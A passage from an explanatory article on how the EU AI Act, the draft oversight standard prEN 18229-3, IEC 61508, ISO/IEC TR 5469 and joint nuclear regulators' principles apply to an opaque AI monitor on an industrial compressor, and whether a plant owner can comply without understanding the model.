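If the plant has reason to think that using the monitor as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, it must tell the vendor or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. A site that can run the compressor only with the AI might then have to stop production. This gives owners a financial reason to keep manual procedures and conventional controls in working order.

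Article 26 also requires the plant to keep the system's logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. That minimum can be too short for faults that develop slowly. If a technician opens a bearing in June and finds damage that began in November, logs kept for only six months will no longer contain the first outputs that missed the damage. The engineer should keep logs at least until the next overhaul has shown which outputs were right.

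### A draft standard for human oversight

Technical standards are meant to turn the Act's broad wording into requirements a vendor can design for and test. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, in English on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to DIN, the public enquiry ran until 7 October. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that key AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The draft could therefore become a standard fairly quickly.

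The standard would still be voluntary. But once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a legal presumption that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers of AI-enabled machinery may use the same standards until the machinery sector has its own. DIN says the draft applies to all sectors and is intended mainly for organisations that supply AI systems, so it would affect plant owners through the products they buy.

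The draft covers practical matters that Article 14 leaves open. DIN lists clauses on how quickly a person must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overload. An operator who has 30 seconds to cancel a shutdown while other alarms sound faces these problems. The draft also distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. A compressor monitor that acts alone might need review after the event, together with limits that an engineer sets in advance.

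Another clause covers testing people for automation bias, which would go further than making them aware of it. For a plant, staged errors in a simulator would be a better test than a questionnaire. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and moving the system to a safe state. The difference between overriding and reversing matters on a compressor, where an operator can override a command to raise the speed but cannot reverse the resulting damage to a bearing.

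### How IEC 61508 treats software

Safety engineers had rules for software long before the AI Act. The IEC 61508 standard is voluntary, but customers write it into contracts and regulators often treat it as good practice. Process plants usually use IEC 61511, the version for their industry.

The standard controls how people develop software instead of giving software its own numerical target. Developers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, and have assessors review the evidence. Higher safety integrity levels require stricter techniques and assessors with greater independence.

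This process suits the relay's rule. An engineer can trace "stop above 107°C" to one comparison and test it at 106 and 108 degrees, but she cannot trace "recognise a failing bearing" to particular weights. A table in the standard's 2010 edition marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. That entry covers one technique for handling faults, not all learned models. The need to trace requirements through the design is a greater obstacle to using learned models.

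Under IEC 61508, the developers of a certified controller are expected to understand the design well enough to justify it, and assessors are expected to examine that justification. The plant owner is not expected to understand every line and, with ordinary software, can rely on the developers' understanding. But the vendor of a large learned model may not have that understanding.

The standard also covers AI that runs beside a safety function. If the two share equipment, designers must show that the AI cannot interfere with the safety function, or treat the AI as safety-related. A separate relay with its own sensor makes it much easier to show that the AI cannot interfere. The engineer can then certify the relay without certifying the monitor.

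### AI inside or alongside a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is meant to connect these rules with machine learning. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies AI by how the AI relates to the safety function, and the compressor can illustrate these classes.

| Usage level | Relationship to the safety function | Example on the compressor |
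|---|---|---|
| A | The AI is part of the safety-related system | The monitor's output cuts power to the motor |
| B | Engineers use the AI only to develop the system | An AI suggests a limit, which engineers check and fix in the relay |
| C | The AI is outside the function but can affect it indirectly | An AI sets the speed and so changes how often the relay has to act |
| D | Separation keeps the AI from affecting the function | An AI plans maintenance from a one-way copy of the data |

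The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards, such as a very simple model. Class II covers AI that does not fully fit those standards but for which other methods can establish the necessary properties. Class III covers AI for which no known set of methods is sufficient. The report discusses properties including transparency, explainability, robustness and the degree of automation.

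Class II may allow an opaque monitor, because evidence other than a readable rule can count, but it is hard to decide how much evidence is enough. For a SIL 1 function, an assessor could accept tests on withheld recordings, limits on the inputs and a conventional backup. For much stricter claims, the zero-failure formula makes tests alone impractical. For many plants, moving the AI to level C or D will be easier than justifying it at level A.

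ISO and IEC planned a more formal successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements that an assessor checks, but it too binds a plant only through a contract or a regulator. An engineer whose vendor refers to TS 22440 should ask which edition the vendor used and who assessed the product against it.

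### Nuclear principles

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sets out principles but creates no new legal duties, so a plant must still satisfy its national regulator under existing rules.

The regulators recommend starting from established nuclear safety and security engineering, and adjusting scrutiny to the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. An AI that suggests inspection dates for an engineer to review would need less evidence than one that moves control rods. The regulators also ask designers to consider how people will work with the AI, how the plant will stay safe if it fails, and how its performance may change over its life.

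Like the older British limit on the reliability assumed for a plant's safety software, this approach does not depend on anyone being able to explain each output.

### Can an owner comply without understanding the model?

A plant owner could meet the requirements of each of these regimes without being able to follow the model's steps from readings to output. The regimes differ in what they require instead.

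| Instrument | Explanation | Independent protection | Human oversight | What takes the place of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | Recommended, adequacy uncertain | Other sensors and a non-AI fallback recommended | Recommended | Outside checks and control over the AI's features |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Limited information, partly "where applicable" | Safe stop, but no second sensor | Required for high-risk systems | The vendor's instructions and trained staff |
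| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Support for interpreting outputs | Transition to a safe state | Main subject | Oversight measures that the vendor designs and tests |
| IEC 61508 | Developers must justify the design | Separation from other software, or treatment as safety-related | Depends on the safety function | The developers' and assessors' understanding |
| TR 5469 | One property among several | Conventional protection is one option | Depends on the use | Evidence suited to the class of AI and its use |
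| 2024 nuclear principles | No general demand to explain every output | Design for AI failure | Recommended | Scrutiny in proportion to the consequences |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring the owner's staff to understand something about the AI itself, but its wording concerns the AI's capacities and limitations. For example, an operator who knows that the monitor does badly in cold starts, even if nobody can explain why, is better prepared than one who can recite how neural networks learn but doesn't know about the cold starts.

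IEC 61508 is stricter about the AI, because someone has to justify how the software works before it can carry out a safety function. But an owner can use a completely opaque monitor and still comply by keeping the monitor outside that function. The relay then protects against an overheating bearing better than a trained overseer and a stop button would, but no relay protects against a shaft crack that only the monitor can detect. In that case, the owner could comply by claiming no safety credit for the monitor, but the crew might still rely on it every night.
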